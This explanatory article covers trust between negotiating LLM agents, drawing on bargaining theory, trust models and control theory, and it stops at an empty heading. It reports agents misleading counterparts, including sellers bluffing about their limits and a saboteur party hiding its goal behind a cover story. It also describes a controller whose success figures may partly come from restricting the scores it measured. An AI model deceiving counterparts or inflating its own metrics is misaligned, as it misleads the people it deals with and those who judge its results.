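# Trust between negotiating AI agents and its effect on deals, manipulation and breakdown

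## What does it mean for one negotiating agent to trust another?

In a negotiation, parties who want different things look for terms they will all accept. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions on behalf of a person or an organisation. When it negotiates, those actions are offers, messages and votes. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that such agents already take part in contract discussions and supplier negotiations. When both sides use one, each agent has to decide how far to rely on what the other says and promises. That choice affects whether they reach a deal, what the deal is worth and whether it lasts.

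### How LLM agents bargain

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of such an agent, which combines a language model with a profile that sets its role, a memory of earlier exchanges, a way to plan, and tools for acting outside the conversation. The agents communicate in ordinary language, which is flexible but ambiguous. "I could probably do 80" might be an offer, a hint or a bluff. Older agent systems used formal languages partly to prevent misreadings.

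Experimenters get round this by making each agent state its offer separately from its talk. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller each receive a private prompt with a role, a product, a short persona, the rules and their own price limit. Every reply contains a message to the other side and an action (offer, accept or reject), with a price if the action is an offer. Both agents submit their prices at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they continue for up to six rounds, and if they still have no deal, both get nothing.

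Larger groups need a voting rule. Sarker and colleagues had five parties (a company, a ministry, local communities and so on) negotiate a project with five issues and four options for each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. One party proposes a package and gives a public reason for it. The other four then vote and give their own reasons, and the package passes if at least four of the five parties accept it, counting the proposer. Each agent also reasons in a private scratchpad. The question of trust arises because the other agents can read an agent's public reasons but not its scratchpad.

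### A buyer at 90 and a seller at 70

A buyer will pay at most 90 for an item because a nearby shop sells the same one for 90. The seller will accept no less than 70 because another customer would pay that. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before walking away. A party's reservation value depends on its best alternative to a deal, so if the shop cuts its price to 85, the buyer's limit also drops to 85.

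Every price between 70 and 90 leaves both sides better off than no deal. That range is the zone of agreement, which in general is the set of deals that every party whose consent is needed prefers to no deal. A party's surplus is what a deal gives it above its reservation value. At a price of 80, the buyer and the seller each have a surplus of 10. At 75, the buyer has 15 and the seller has 5. The two surpluses always add up to 20, so the price only determines how the buyer and seller split that total, and they lose all of it if they don't trade.

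The buyer opens at 60 and the seller at 100. Both offers lie outside the zone of agreement, and neither party knows where the zone is. A concession is a move from one's last offer towards the other side's, such as the buyer going from 60 to 68. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, describes each agent as having to interpret the other's behaviour from such signals and keep deciding whether to continue, agree or walk away. If they walk away, they lose a joint gain of 20. This is a breakdown, a negotiation that ends without a deal although the zone of agreement was not empty. If the buyer's limit had been 65, there would have been no zone of agreement, and ending the talks would have been the correct result rather than a breakdown.

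The zone determines which deals are possible, but not which one the parties will reach. When two parties know each other's limits, a standard benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximizes the product of the two surpluses. Here the product is (90 − price) × (price − 70), which peaks at 100 when the price is 80 and falls to 75 when the price is 75. People seem to find such midpoints without much help. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the zone ran from $225,000 to $235,000. Human negotiators reliably settled around $230,000, while LLM buyers that could exchange only numbers opened rigidly at the bottom of the zone.

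A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that LLM agents bargain well, because they do not always respect their reservation values, which are supposed to be hard limits. In the baseline games of Sarker and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning off reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its reservation value, was 67.8%. With reasoning on, the figures were 95.5% and 14.7%.

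### Statements, promises and intentions

"Do you trust the seller?" is at least three questions.

The buyer may have to decide whether to believe a statement. The seller writes, "I can't go below 86," but its limit is 70, so this is a false claim about its current position. Milder forms of misleading are more common in practice. In one run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a seller agent with a limit of $1.29 offered its rice at $1.95 and called that a fair price. They define credulity as the tendency to accept claims one cannot verify. They also caution that words such as "lying" and "believing", when applied to these agents, are metaphors for patterns of behaviour and do not imply real states of mind.

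A promise is different because nothing yet makes it true or false. "Pay me now and I'll deliver on Friday" depends on what the seller does on Friday. Trust in a promise is the sense closest to the definition that *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) takes from the American Psychological Association's dictionary, which is confidence that others will do what they say they will do. A seller can break a promise without being dishonest. The seller may have meant it but lacked the stock, and an LLM agent whose memory does not retain the promise until Friday will break it without planning to cheat.

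Trust can also concern the other side's intentions. The seller may not want to sell and may be stalling, or trying to learn the buyer's limit for use in another negotiation. It could do this while making only true statements and no promises. Sarker and colleagues build their experiment on this case. One of the five parties secretly prefers no agreement and is instructed to keep its public explanations consistent with a plausible cover story. When it votes no, the honest parties cannot tell directly whether it is sabotaging the talks or is sincere but demanding.

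An agent can deserve trust in some of these respects and not in others. Many hard bargainers bluff about their limits but then fully honour the contract. An agent that labels such a bargainer "dishonest" and walks away gives up a sound deal.

### Trust, trustworthiness and numbers

Trust belongs to the one who relies, trustworthiness to the one relied upon. Robbins (2016), a sociologist, defines trust as a belief about another person's trustworthiness in a particular matter, held while the outcome is unknown. The belief can be wrong. In the bargaining experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a separate language model rated honesty and credulity, each from 0 to 4 with a neutral midpoint of 2. Where the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own, sellers run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.09 for honesty, and the buyers facing them scored 2.58 for credulity. The trust ran somewhat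 ahead of the trustworthiness. (It did not cost these buyers much: they still took about 70% of the surplus, so other forces were at work on the price.)

An agent can report full confidence in its counterpart and still refuse to pay in advance. Buyl and colleagues compared language models' answers on a trust questionnaire with their behavior when asked to invest money or change their minds, and found either little correlation or a strongly negative one. It seems safest to define trust as both the probability an agent assigns to another's honesty or reliability and its willingness to act on that probability.

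Computer scientists began representing trust as a number well before language models. Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), gave artificial agents trust values from −1 up to, but not including, +1, and distinguished three kinds. Basic trust is an agent's overall disposition to trust, shaped by its whole history. General trust is its trust in one particular other agent. Situational trust is its trust in that agent for a given job. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. An agent calculates situational trust from its general trust in the other agent and how useful and important the situation is to it, and cooperates if the result is above a threshold.

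On Marsh's scale, zero means no trust either way, as with a stranger, while a negative value means distrust, which normally requires some acquaintance. He left out +1 because he held that blind trust involves no weighing of evidence and so is not trust. The resulting number is hard to interpret, because Marsh describes it informally as a probability, and probabilities can't be negative. He also discusses the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined trust as the subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action, judged before one can check. Gambetta's scale runs from 0 to 1 and can be used directly to calculate risks, but it loses Marsh's distinction, since a stranger and an old acquaintance who keeps exactly half of his promises may both score 0.5.

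Most later work also represented trust as a number between 0 and 1, and focused on how to calculate it. Reputation systems such as FIRE and TRAVOS estimate an agent's reliability from past dealings and use the estimate to choose partners. The beta reputation system bases its estimate on counts of good and bad experiences. Sarker and colleagues apply this approach to LLM agents. Each of their five parties holds a private score between 0 and 1 for each of the other four, and A's trust in B need not equal B's trust in A. Using one score per counterpart is convenient, but it combines trust in statements, promises and intentions back into a single figure, so an agent that sees a score of 0.4 cannot tell whether to doubt the other's word or its motives.

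### When to rely on a promise

A numerical measure of trust is useful once there is a rule for acting on it. The sociologist Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated placing trust as a bet. In his example, a London banker at Hambros had £200,000 paid to a shipyard in Amsterdam on a Friday afternoon, based on a telephone call from a Norwegian shipowner and with no contract signed. The decision to trust depends on the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, the gain if it does, and the loss if it does not.

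Call the probability p, the gain g and the loss l, both measured against not relying at all. Relying on the promise brings g with probability p and costs l with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is p × g − (1 − p) × l. This is at least zero when p × g ≥ (1 − p) × l, and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ l / (g + l).

Coleman stated the same condition as odds: place trust if p / (1 − p) is greater than l / g.

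Suppose the buyer and the seller agree on 70, the best price the buyer could hope for, but the seller wants 60 in advance and the remaining 10 on delivery. If the item arrives, the buyer has paid 70 for something worth 90, so g = 20. If it doesn't arrive, the buyer loses 60, so l = 60. The threshold is 60 / (20 + 60) = 0.75, so the buyer should pay in advance only if it thinks the chance of delivery is at least 75%.

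Changing the terms changes how much trust the deal needs. If the deposit is 20 instead of 60, the threshold falls to 20 / 40, or 0.5. If the deposit stays at 60 but the price is 80, the gain falls to 10 and the threshold rises to about 0.86. A negotiator who doubts the other side can therefore bargain over the deposit, which is often easier than finding out whether the doubt is justified. The banker knew exactly how much he could lose, but the gain, future business from the shipowner, was vague. If that business had been worth £10,000 (an invented figure), he would have needed to be about 95% sure.

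Under this rule, small errors in trust often do no harm, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. Raising the buyer's trust from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, does not change the decision. Coleman makes the related point that people gather information to move their estimate well away from the critical value. Errors that cross the threshold are costly whether the buyer trusts too little or too much. If the seller in fact delivers 95% of the time and the buyer puts the chance at 0.6, the buyer refuses and passes up an expected gain of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 60 = 16. If the seller delivers half the time and the buyer puts the chance at 0.9, the buyer pays and loses 20 on average.

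The rule assumes an agent that is indifferent to risk. It also takes p as given, although p should depend on how much the other party would gain by cheating. A seller who keeps the 60 and sells the item to its other customer for 70 ends up with 130, compared with 70 for honest delivery. Marsh reproduces a 1970 index by Boyle and Bonacich that includes this temptation: √(r × t) / g, where r is the loss from cooperating with a cheat, g is the gain from mutual cooperation and t is the extra profit from cheating a cooperator. The higher the index, the less likely cooperation is. Marsh thinks the index is simplistic, but a buyer that ignored t would have trouble estimating p.

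### Three senses of stability

People who call a negotiation "stable" may mean any of three things, and trust bears on each differently.

Convergence means that successive offers settle on one deal. For example, a buyer offers 60, 70, 76 and then 80, while the seller asks for 100, 90, 84 and then 80. An agreement is self-enforcing if no party gains by breaking it, even without an outside enforcer. If the agents agree on a price of 70 with 60 paid in advance, their offers have converged, but the agreement is not self-enforcing, because the seller does better by taking the advance and disappearing (unless it hopes for more business from the same buyer). Robustness means that a false message or one hostile party does not overturn the outcome.

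Trusting each other's statements tends to help agents converge. If each side reveals its true limit and believes the other, they can settle at 80 in a single exchange. But if the seller falsely claims that it cannot go below 86, a buyer that believes this sees a zone from 86 to 90 and may well split it at 88. They converge just as quickly, but the buyer's surplus drops from 10 to 2. There is some evidence that LLM agents have this weakness. Buyl and colleagues found that building trust made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, significantly easier to persuade even when the arguments stayed the same. Disbelieving every claim can also be harmful. If the seller's limit really is 86 and the buyer dismisses the claim and holds out for 80, the talks break down even though both sides would have accepted a price between 86 and 90.

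Trust in a promise matters most when the agreement is not self-enforcing, meaning that one side would gain by breaking it. If a buyer knows that the seller will earn more by delivering than by keeping the deposit without delivering, the buyer can go ahead without trusting the seller's character. If the seller would earn more by cheating, the buyer will pay the deposit only if it trusts the seller or someone can enforce the deal. Without an enforcer, the deal depends on the seller keeping its promise.

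Trust in intentions can make a group more robust if the agents judge correctly whom to trust. Under the four-out-of-five rule of Sarker and colleagues, a lone saboteur can block a package only if an honest party also refuses it. An honest party that has learned to discount the saboteur's objections is harder to persuade.

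## How can a negotiation be described as a control problem?

Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system by watching how it responds. ("Control" here does not refer to keeping unsafe AI in check.) A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the target, adjusts the heating and measures again. A negotiating agent follows a similar loop when it makes an offer, reads the reply and adjusts its next offer.

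Take again the buyer with a limit of 90 and the seller with a limit of 70. The state of their negotiation is the information needed to predict the next moves: the standing offers of 60 and 100, each side's beliefs about the other's limit, and how far each trusts the other. The inputs are the offers and messages an agent can use to change that state. The feedback is the other side's reply. Disturbances are events that change the state without the agent having chosen them, such as the nearby shop cutting its price to 80 halfway through the talks or the seller lying about its costs. The goal is a deal at a price between 70 and 90.

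Unlike the thermostat, the buyer can't measure its distance from the goal, only the gap of 40 between the offers. An agent that only tries to close that gap may agree to terms it should have refused, so the description must include its reservation value as a separate limit on what it may offer.

The description also depends on who the controller is. If the buyer plans its concessions and treats the seller as part of its environment, the negotiation is an ordinary control problem with one controller. If both sides adjust to each other, each one's output is the other's input, so the analysis has to cover both loops together. A company that runs a marketplace for agents makes no offers, but it can influence both agents by setting deadlines, the order of moves and the form that messages take.

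### Conceding by the clock

The simplest way to steer is to decide in advance how fast to give ground. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) proposed a well-known rule of this kind for software agents, and researchers have spent much of the time since then working out how to set its shape parameter. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, use a simplified version. With the buyer's numbers it reads

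offer(t) = 60 + t^(1/β) × (90 − 60),

where t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and β is the shape parameter. When β is below 1 the exponent is above 1, and a fraction raised to a high power is small, so the buyer hardly moves until late. Negotiation researchers call this late-conceding curve Boulware. When β is above 1 the buyer gives most of its ground early, and the curve is a Conceder.

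| Time used | β = 0.4 (Boulware) | β = 1 (linear) | β = 3 (Conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.9 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| 50% | 65.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| 75% | 74.6 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 100% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Engineers would call this open-loop control, because the size of each offer doesn't depend on what the seller does. The seller's replies affect only when the buyer accepts, which happens once the seller's price is at least as good for the buyer as the buyer's own next offer. The rule takes little compute and is easy to audit, but it is easy to exploit. All three curves end at 90, so a seller who recognises the pattern and knows the deadline can ask for 90 and wait.

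Nguyen and colleagues apply the rule to freight brokerage, where a broker negotiates with a carrier over the rate for a load and a pricing model supplies the broker's target. They set β = 3 / spread, where the spread is the percentage difference between the lowest rate and the target. A spread of 1% gives β = 3. The broker has little to gain by holding out over 1% and needs the load moved, so it concedes early. A spread of 7.5% gives β = 0.4, and the broker holds firm.

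The formula can make the buyer retract an offer when a disturbance arrives during the talks. Suppose the buyer is on the linear curve with ten rounds and has offered 75 by round five. The shop now cuts its price to 80, so the buyer's limit drops to 80 as well. The new curve runs from 60 to 80, and at round six it gives 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 72, which is 3 less than the buyer has already offered. Nguyen and colleagues argue that in freight, the other side reads a retraction as bad faith.

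The remedy is to find the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continue from there. On a curve from 60 to 80, an offer of 75 is three quarters of the way along, at position 7.5 out of 10. The rule rounds this up to 8, so the next offer is 76. If the target has fallen below the last offer, the broker keeps its last offer. This protects the broker's reputation but holds it to a rate that its pricing model no longer supports.

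Nguyen and colleagues simulated 115,125 negotiations with synthetic loads, moving the target by 5 to 40% during each one, and their pricing formula never retracted an offer. The formula reached agreement rates and savings similar to those of a 20-billion-parameter language model that set its own prices. In their design, a language model is optional and only turns the formula's numbers into sentences, so a carrier can't use messages to talk the broker into a higher rate or to give it useful information.

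### Matching the other side's concessions

A rule that responds to the other side closes the loop. The usual one is tit-for-tat, in which an agent gives back what it has just received. The following illustration uses invented numbers. The buyer moves first, from 60 to 68, a concession of 8. From then on each side concedes a fraction r of the other's last concession, so the seller comes down by 8r, the buyer goes up by 8r², and so on. For r below 1 the concessions add up to

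8 + 8r + 8r² + … = 8 / (1 − r),

and the talks succeed only if this total covers the gap of 40.

At r = 0.7, the concessions total about 26.7, which leaves a gap of about 13.3, and the talks break down. At r = 0.8, the total approaches the required 40 in ever smaller steps but never reaches it, so this is the boundary between breakdown and agreement. At r = 0.9, the series would add up to 80, twice what is needed. The first six concessions total 37.5, and the seventh closes the gap at a price of about 82.2. The buyer pays slightly more than the midpoint because it moved first.

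At r = 0.7, the negotiation breaks down even though a deal would benefit both parties. The buyer ends at about 75.7 and the seller at about 89.0, both inside the zone of agreement, so either party would do better to accept the other's last offer than to walk away. The loop is stable in the engineer's usual sense, because the concessions die away instead of growing, but it settles with a gap between the offers, which engineers call a steady-state error. The gap remains because the rule does not take its size into account.

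An agent might return only 70% of a concession because it doubts that the concession is real or will be followed by more. A seller that lowers its price by 8 may have started from an inflated price, in which case it has given up nothing, or it may plan to stop there. The less the buyer trusts the move, the less it gives in return. r can then be read as trust, in the sense of willingness to act, and the example shows how a modest difference in trust can decide whether there is a deal. But a patient or greedy agent would also have a low r, so an observer can't infer trust from the concessions alone.

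A larger first concession can reduce the trust needed for a deal. The boundary is at r = 1 − (first concession / gap), so if the buyer had opened with 12 instead of 8, a fraction just above 0.7 would have been enough. The two fractions can also differ. If the seller matches each concession in full, the buyer has to return more than 0.6 of what it receives. If the buyer returns less, the talks fail unless the seller concedes more than it receives.

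Nguyen and colleagues included a broker that deals with the stalling. It matches the carrier's concession in dollars, but when that concession falls below 5% of the room the broker has left, the broker has a 30% chance of giving up 15% of that room unprompted. They call this generous tit-for-tat, after work by Nowak and Sigmund on how cooperation survives occasional defections. Each side could go further and concede a fixed share of the remaining gap, say 20%, which also makes the first concession 8. The gap then shrinks from 40 to 32 to 25.6 and on towards zero. This rule is better than matching at reaching a deal but worse at resisting a stubborn counterpart. If the seller never moves, a buyer using it keeps conceding until it reaches its limit of 90, whereas a buyer that only matches stops after losing 8.

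### Trust as part of the state

So far r has been a constant. In a real negotiation, trust changes with what the other side does, so it is part of the state and needs a rule for how it changes.

Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, use the simplest such rule. One player either sends a costly signal of good faith in each round (s = 1) or doesn't (s = 0). The other player's trust T then becomes

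T(next) = λ × T + (1 − λ) × s,

and that player cooperates whenever T is at or above a threshold. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is memory. The result is a running average of past behaviour in which older rounds count for less. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman point out that it is not a probability worked out from evidence about a hidden type, as in the standard game theory of reputation. Both players can see all the actions and the score itself, so the first player can steer T directly.

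A player could easily abuse this. With a threshold of 0.5 and a long memory (λ = 0.9), a newcomer starting from zero needs seven good rounds to earn cooperation, but a partner that has reached 0.9 can cheat until the sixth betrayal in a row takes its score below the threshold. With a short memory (λ = 0.3), one betrayal takes the score from 0.9 to 0.27, but a single good round brings it back to 0.78. No value of λ makes trust slow to earn and quick to lose, because the same parameter sets how fast trust rises and how fast it falls.

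Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, separate them. Coopetition is their subject, relationships in which organisations cooperate and compete at once. Each party keeps two numbers about each other party, both between 0 and 1: current trust T, and reputation damage R, which records past violations. A signal s, between −1 and 1, measures how far the other's behaviour lies above or below an expected baseline. With the typical values that they suggest, trust changes by

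- 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R) when s is positive,
- 0.30 × s × T × (1 + 0.5 × D) when s is negative,

where D is how much the party depends on the other. A violation also raises R, by 0.60 × |s| × (1 − R), and R then fades by 3% per period.

In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) link trust to behaviour by multiplying the strength of a party's response to its partner's recent moves by its level of trust. This is close to reading r as trust, so the two illustrations can be combined. Suppose r equals T, trust starts at 0.9 with no damage to reputation, and D is 0.5. At this level of trust, the buyer and seller close their gap at the seventh concession. Before their next negotiation, one party commits a moderate violation (s = −0.5). Trust drops to 0.73 and R rises to 0.30. If both sides now concede at a rate of 0.73, their concessions total about 30, too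 little to close the gap, and the talks break down. It takes eight periods of moderately good behaviour (s = 0.5) to bring trust back to the boundary of 0.8, and 25 to bring it back to 0.9.

As Pant and Yu write the equation in their 2025 report, the factor (1 − R) slows the recovery of trust, although they describe it as a ceiling on recovery. It makes each gain smaller, but the damage fades, so trust keeps rising unless there are new violations. In the example, trust needs 25 periods with the factor and would need 20 without it. Their figures don't settle whether recovery has a ceiling, because they report a median recovery of 111% after 35 periods of cooperation, but elsewhere a maximum of 54% after severe violations.

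Pant and Yu cite some evidence for the asymmetry from psychology, where Slovic and others found that people's trust is easier to destroy than to create. Pant and Yu's own simulations add less evidence. Trust fell a median of three times as fast as it rose across 78,125 parameter settings, but they had chosen a loss rate three times the gain rate as their typical case. They also scored the model against the history of the Renault-Nissan alliance from 1999 to 2025, and it matched 49 of 60 points. This evidence is limited because it covers one alliance between car makers and they scored their own model. Whether LLM agents lose trust faster than they gain it would have to be tested separately.

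The choice of baseline alone can erode trust between two agents that both mean to be generous. Pant and Yu allow the baseline to come from norms, contracts or past behaviour. Suppose each agent uses its own last concession as the baseline for judging the reply. Under the matching rule with r = 0.9, a buyer that concedes 8 gets 7.2 back and records a small violation. Its trust falls and it returns less, so the seller records a violation and loses trust too.

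### Revising beliefs until the prices meet

Offers can also converge because the parties change their minds about what the item is worth. *A Projected Gradient Dynamical System Modeling the Dynamics of Bargaining* (Pinheiro, Pinto and colleagues, 2011) models this for an asset whose value depends on the future state of the economy. Each agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, which determine its reservation price. The seller's reservation price starts above the buyer's, so there is no zone of agreement. The agents create one by revising their probabilities.

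The buyer and seller update their beliefs by jointly reducing a single function. The function adds up how far the seller's beliefs have moved, how far the buyer's have moved, and a penalty that grows with the distance between their two prices. A weight λ (unrelated to the memory parameter above) sets the relative importance of the first two parts, so that the agent with more bargaining power changes its beliefs less. At each step, both agents find the small change in their beliefs that would lower the function fastest, which is the gradient part. The result may not be a valid set of probabilities, so the model replaces it with the nearest valid set, which is the projection. The agents then move a fraction α of the way to that set and repeat the process.

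Pinheiro and colleagues report that if α is small enough, the two reservation prices become equal and the trade takes place at that price. In a second version, the penalty pulls both prices towards a weighted average of the previous two. If the seller's price is 100 and the buyer's is 60, equal weights first pull both towards 80. If all the weight is on the seller's price, the seller stays at 100 and the buyer moves up to 100.

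The result needs a good deal to hold. The agents' utility functions must be smooth and increasing, with each extra unit of money worth less than the last. The steps must be small. Both agents must state their reservation prices truthfully and then follow the common procedure, although each would gain by exaggerating its price or its reluctance to move. The published proof also has a gap, because at one step it squares a sum and leaves out the cross term, so convergence is better taken as a claim than as an established theorem. What the model does supply is a clear picture of bargaining between fully trusting parties. Each treats the other's price as honest information and lets it change its own beliefs. (Related models, in which the members of a group average their opinions with weights for trust, matter more for the question of what one dishonest member can do.)

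### The counterpart has plans of its own

The most serious objection to describing bargaining as control is that a seller, unlike a room with a thermostat, responds in order to get a better price.

In the matching example, the buyer returns 0.9 of every concession, and the seller notices this and cuts its own fraction from 0.9 to 0.75. The gap still closes, but it takes fourteen concessions instead of seven, and the price is about 83.0 instead of 82.2. The seller has gained by acting less trusting than it is, though the talks would have broken down if it had gone below about 0.73. The seller's best fraction therefore depends on the buyer's. A buyer that expects this has reason to change its own fraction, so neither agent has a fixed system to control any longer.

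Game theorists call this a dynamic game, in which several players act over time and each chooses a plan knowing that the others are doing the same. The aim is to find an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone, rather than a controller for a system whose behaviour is taken as given. The trust equations can be used unchanged to describe how trust moves during the game. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman treat T as the state, let each player's action depend on it, and look for pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other at every level of trust.

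Lies also need a different place in the description, because they aren't disturbances in the usual sense. Engineers normally use that word for something that doesn't depend on the controller's weaknesses, such as wind, which hits an aircraft whatever autopilot is on board. A seller picks its lie with the buyer's likely reaction in mind, and will pick a different one if the buyer's reactions change. Engineers do have methods that guard against the worst disturbance up to a given size. But a buyer that applies such a method to a seller's claims has to prepare for the most damaging lie every time, so it will also dismiss the seller whose limit really is 86.

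The buyer can't see the most important part of the state, which is the seller's limit. Suppose the seller's prices run 100, 92.8, 87.0. A seller with a limit of 70 that is conceding slowly could produce that sequence, and so could a seller with a limit of 86 that has little left to concede. Control engineers call a state observable if it can be worked out from the measurements, and this one can't be. The buyer can only assign a probability to each possibility and revise it as offers come in. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier agents that did this with Bayesian learning, estimating an opponent's preferences from its bids. But an opponent that knows its bids are being used this way has a reason to make misleading ones.

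### Steering both agents from outside

A designer who sets the rules avoids part of this difficulty because the designer isn't either party's rival. Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, tried this in simulation. One LLM agent, on a financial firm's website, tried to persuade a visitor to contact an adviser. A second LLM agent played the visitor and resisted. The task was more persuasion than bargaining, but the agents had opposed aims.

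The designers placed a controller above both agents. Each turn, it compared the visitor agent's self-reported resistance score with a target. It then computed a correction from the present error, the sum of all errors so far, and the change since the last turn. This is a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, a standard feedback device in engineering. Unlike the matching rule, it sums errors over time, so the correction grows if a conversation stalls short of its target. A second component tracked the visitor's probable intent, and a third chose among four sales approaches.

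Over about 60,000 simulated visits, the full system got 78.1% of visitors to contact an adviser, compared with 46.1% when the site agent had only a system prompt. But the controller worked by restricting the range of resistance scores that the visitor agent could report next, and a visit counted as a success only if the final score was low enough. Part of the gain may therefore come from the controller's direct effect on the reported scores. The full system also added all three components at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much feedback control contributed. A marketplace copying the method would need access to the inner workings of both agents, which is unlikely when the agents belong to different companies.

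The designers also chose the system's goal, which was to get visitors to contact an adviser. Liss and colleagues note that this is not always the best outcome for the visitor. Among recently bereaved visitors, the language model alone got 90.1% to make contact and the controlled system only 65.6%, because the controlled system imposed a sales structure where sympathy was enough. Anyone who steers a negotiation from outside has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and the rate of agreement is the easiest thing to measure.

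### What the stability proofs cover

Control engineers usually want a proof that a system will settle before they rely on it. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives such proofs for an AI agent inside a feedback loop. The proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If this quantity keeps shrinking fast enough, the system settles at the target.

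They begin with an agent whose settings are frozen and suppose that the quantity shrinks at a rate γ. Anything the agent changes while it is running uses up some of that rate. If it adapts its parameters at a speed of at most ρ, and L measures how sensitive the Lyapunov function is to those parameters, the rate drops to γ − Lρ. If the agent also switches between strategies, each switch can multiply the quantity by up to some factor ν. The switches must then be, on average, more than

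ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

apart. To take invented numbers, let γ be 0.5 per round and ν be 2. An agent that doesn't adapt must keep to a strategy for about 1.4 rounds on average. If adapting uses up 0.3 of the rate, it must keep to it for about 3.5 rounds.

For a negotiator, the parameters could be its trust scores and the strategies could be a firm posture and a soft one. The faster it revises its trust, the less often it can safely change posture. Eslami and Yu stress that an agent can become unstable by always picking the strategy that looks best at the moment. In their simulation, each of two strategies is stable alone, but switching between them too quickly makes the system unstable. Their formula put the minimum safe time between switches at 1.30 seconds, while the boundary in the simulation was about 1.2 seconds.

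If a buyer pays deposits only when its trust in a seller is above 0.75, and its trust score moves between 0.74 and 0.76, it would pay in one round and refuse in the next. Hysteresis prevents this by using one threshold for switching in one direction and a different one for switching back. The buyer might start paying deposits once its trust passes 0.8, and stop only if it falls below 0.7.

In their main theorem, delays, changes to the agent's goals, and changes to how its components are connected also count toward the same budget. If the total stays below γ, the system settles. The condition is conservative, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

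Applying this approach to LLM agents would require values for quantities such as L, which Eslami and Yu concede may be hard to establish for a language model. They also set the ambiguity of language to zero in their equations, but that ambiguity is a large part of the problem for agents that bargain in ordinary sentences.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey engineered systems such as power grids and robots and reach a similar conclusion. They treat a language model's error as a disturbance that stays within a given size with some probability. If the rest of the system can absorb disturbances of that size, it will stay near its target, though its worst-case distance from the target grows with the error. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem of their field. They advise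 letting the language model adjust goals and limits slowly while a conventional controller with proven properties does the fast work. The freight broker of Nguyen and colleagues follows a stricter version of this advice, since its language model has no role in setting the price. The template covers mistakes made by one's own model but gives no such bound for a counterpart that is trying to mislead that model.

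Eslami and Yu's proofs cover only a single agent. They leave distributed conditions for future work, but they do identify the difficulty with several agents. How fast one agent adapts and how often another switches strategy both draw on the same margin, and agents that share no internal state cannot check alone that the total is within it. They suggest either a budget that the agents share or a supervisor that regulates them jointly. Two rivals in a negotiation would find a shared budget hard to arrange, because each would have to disclose how quickly it revises its trust and how readily it changes its strategy. The seller that cut its fraction to 0.75 shows what a counterpart can do with that kind of information.

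## When should an agent believe what the other side says?

The seller, whose limit is 70, gains if the buyer believes its false claim that it can't accept less than 86. The buyer, whose limit is 90, has the same incentive to claim that it can't pay more than 74, and each party knows that the other has a reason to lie.

Exaggeration is also risky. If the seller insists on 86 and the buyer on 74, they lose a deal worth 20. Each side therefore has to choose how far to exaggerate, and game theorists have worked out what happens when both choose well.

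### Exaggeration in a sealed-offer game

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a game in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed offer. Suppose they trade at the midpoint of the two offers if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the simplest case to solve, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c (their reservation values) are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of each other, and each party knows only its own.

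Suppose the asks are spread evenly upwards from a lowest ask a. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it gains some trades with sellers that ask almost exactly b, and each of these is worth v − b. But it also pays half of the increase on every trade that it would have won anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − a. The best bid balances the two effects:

v − b = (b − a) / 2, so b = (2/3)v + (1/3)a.

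By the same reasoning, the seller's best ask is (2/3)c plus a third of the highest bid. The highest bid comes from a buyer with v = 1 and the lowest ask from a seller with c = 0. Solving for both gives a highest bid of 3/4 and a lowest ask of 1/4, so

bid = (2/3)v + 1/12 and ask = (2/3)c + 1/4.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 points above the seller's. The buyer with a limit of 90 bids about 68.3 and the seller with a limit of 70 asks about 71.7, so they don't trade.

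The difference d = v − c has density 1 − d between 0 and 1. If the parties traded whenever d was positive, the expected gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. If they trade only when d is at least 1/4, the expected gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gain. They miss the least valuable 44% of the worthwhile trades.

If both parties were honest, they would lose nothing. But when only one is honest, the other can gain by misstating its limit. If the seller always asked exactly its cost, the buyer with a limit of 90 would do best to bid 60, for an expected gain of 27, compared with 20.25 if it bid 90.

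### Why better rules don't remove the loss

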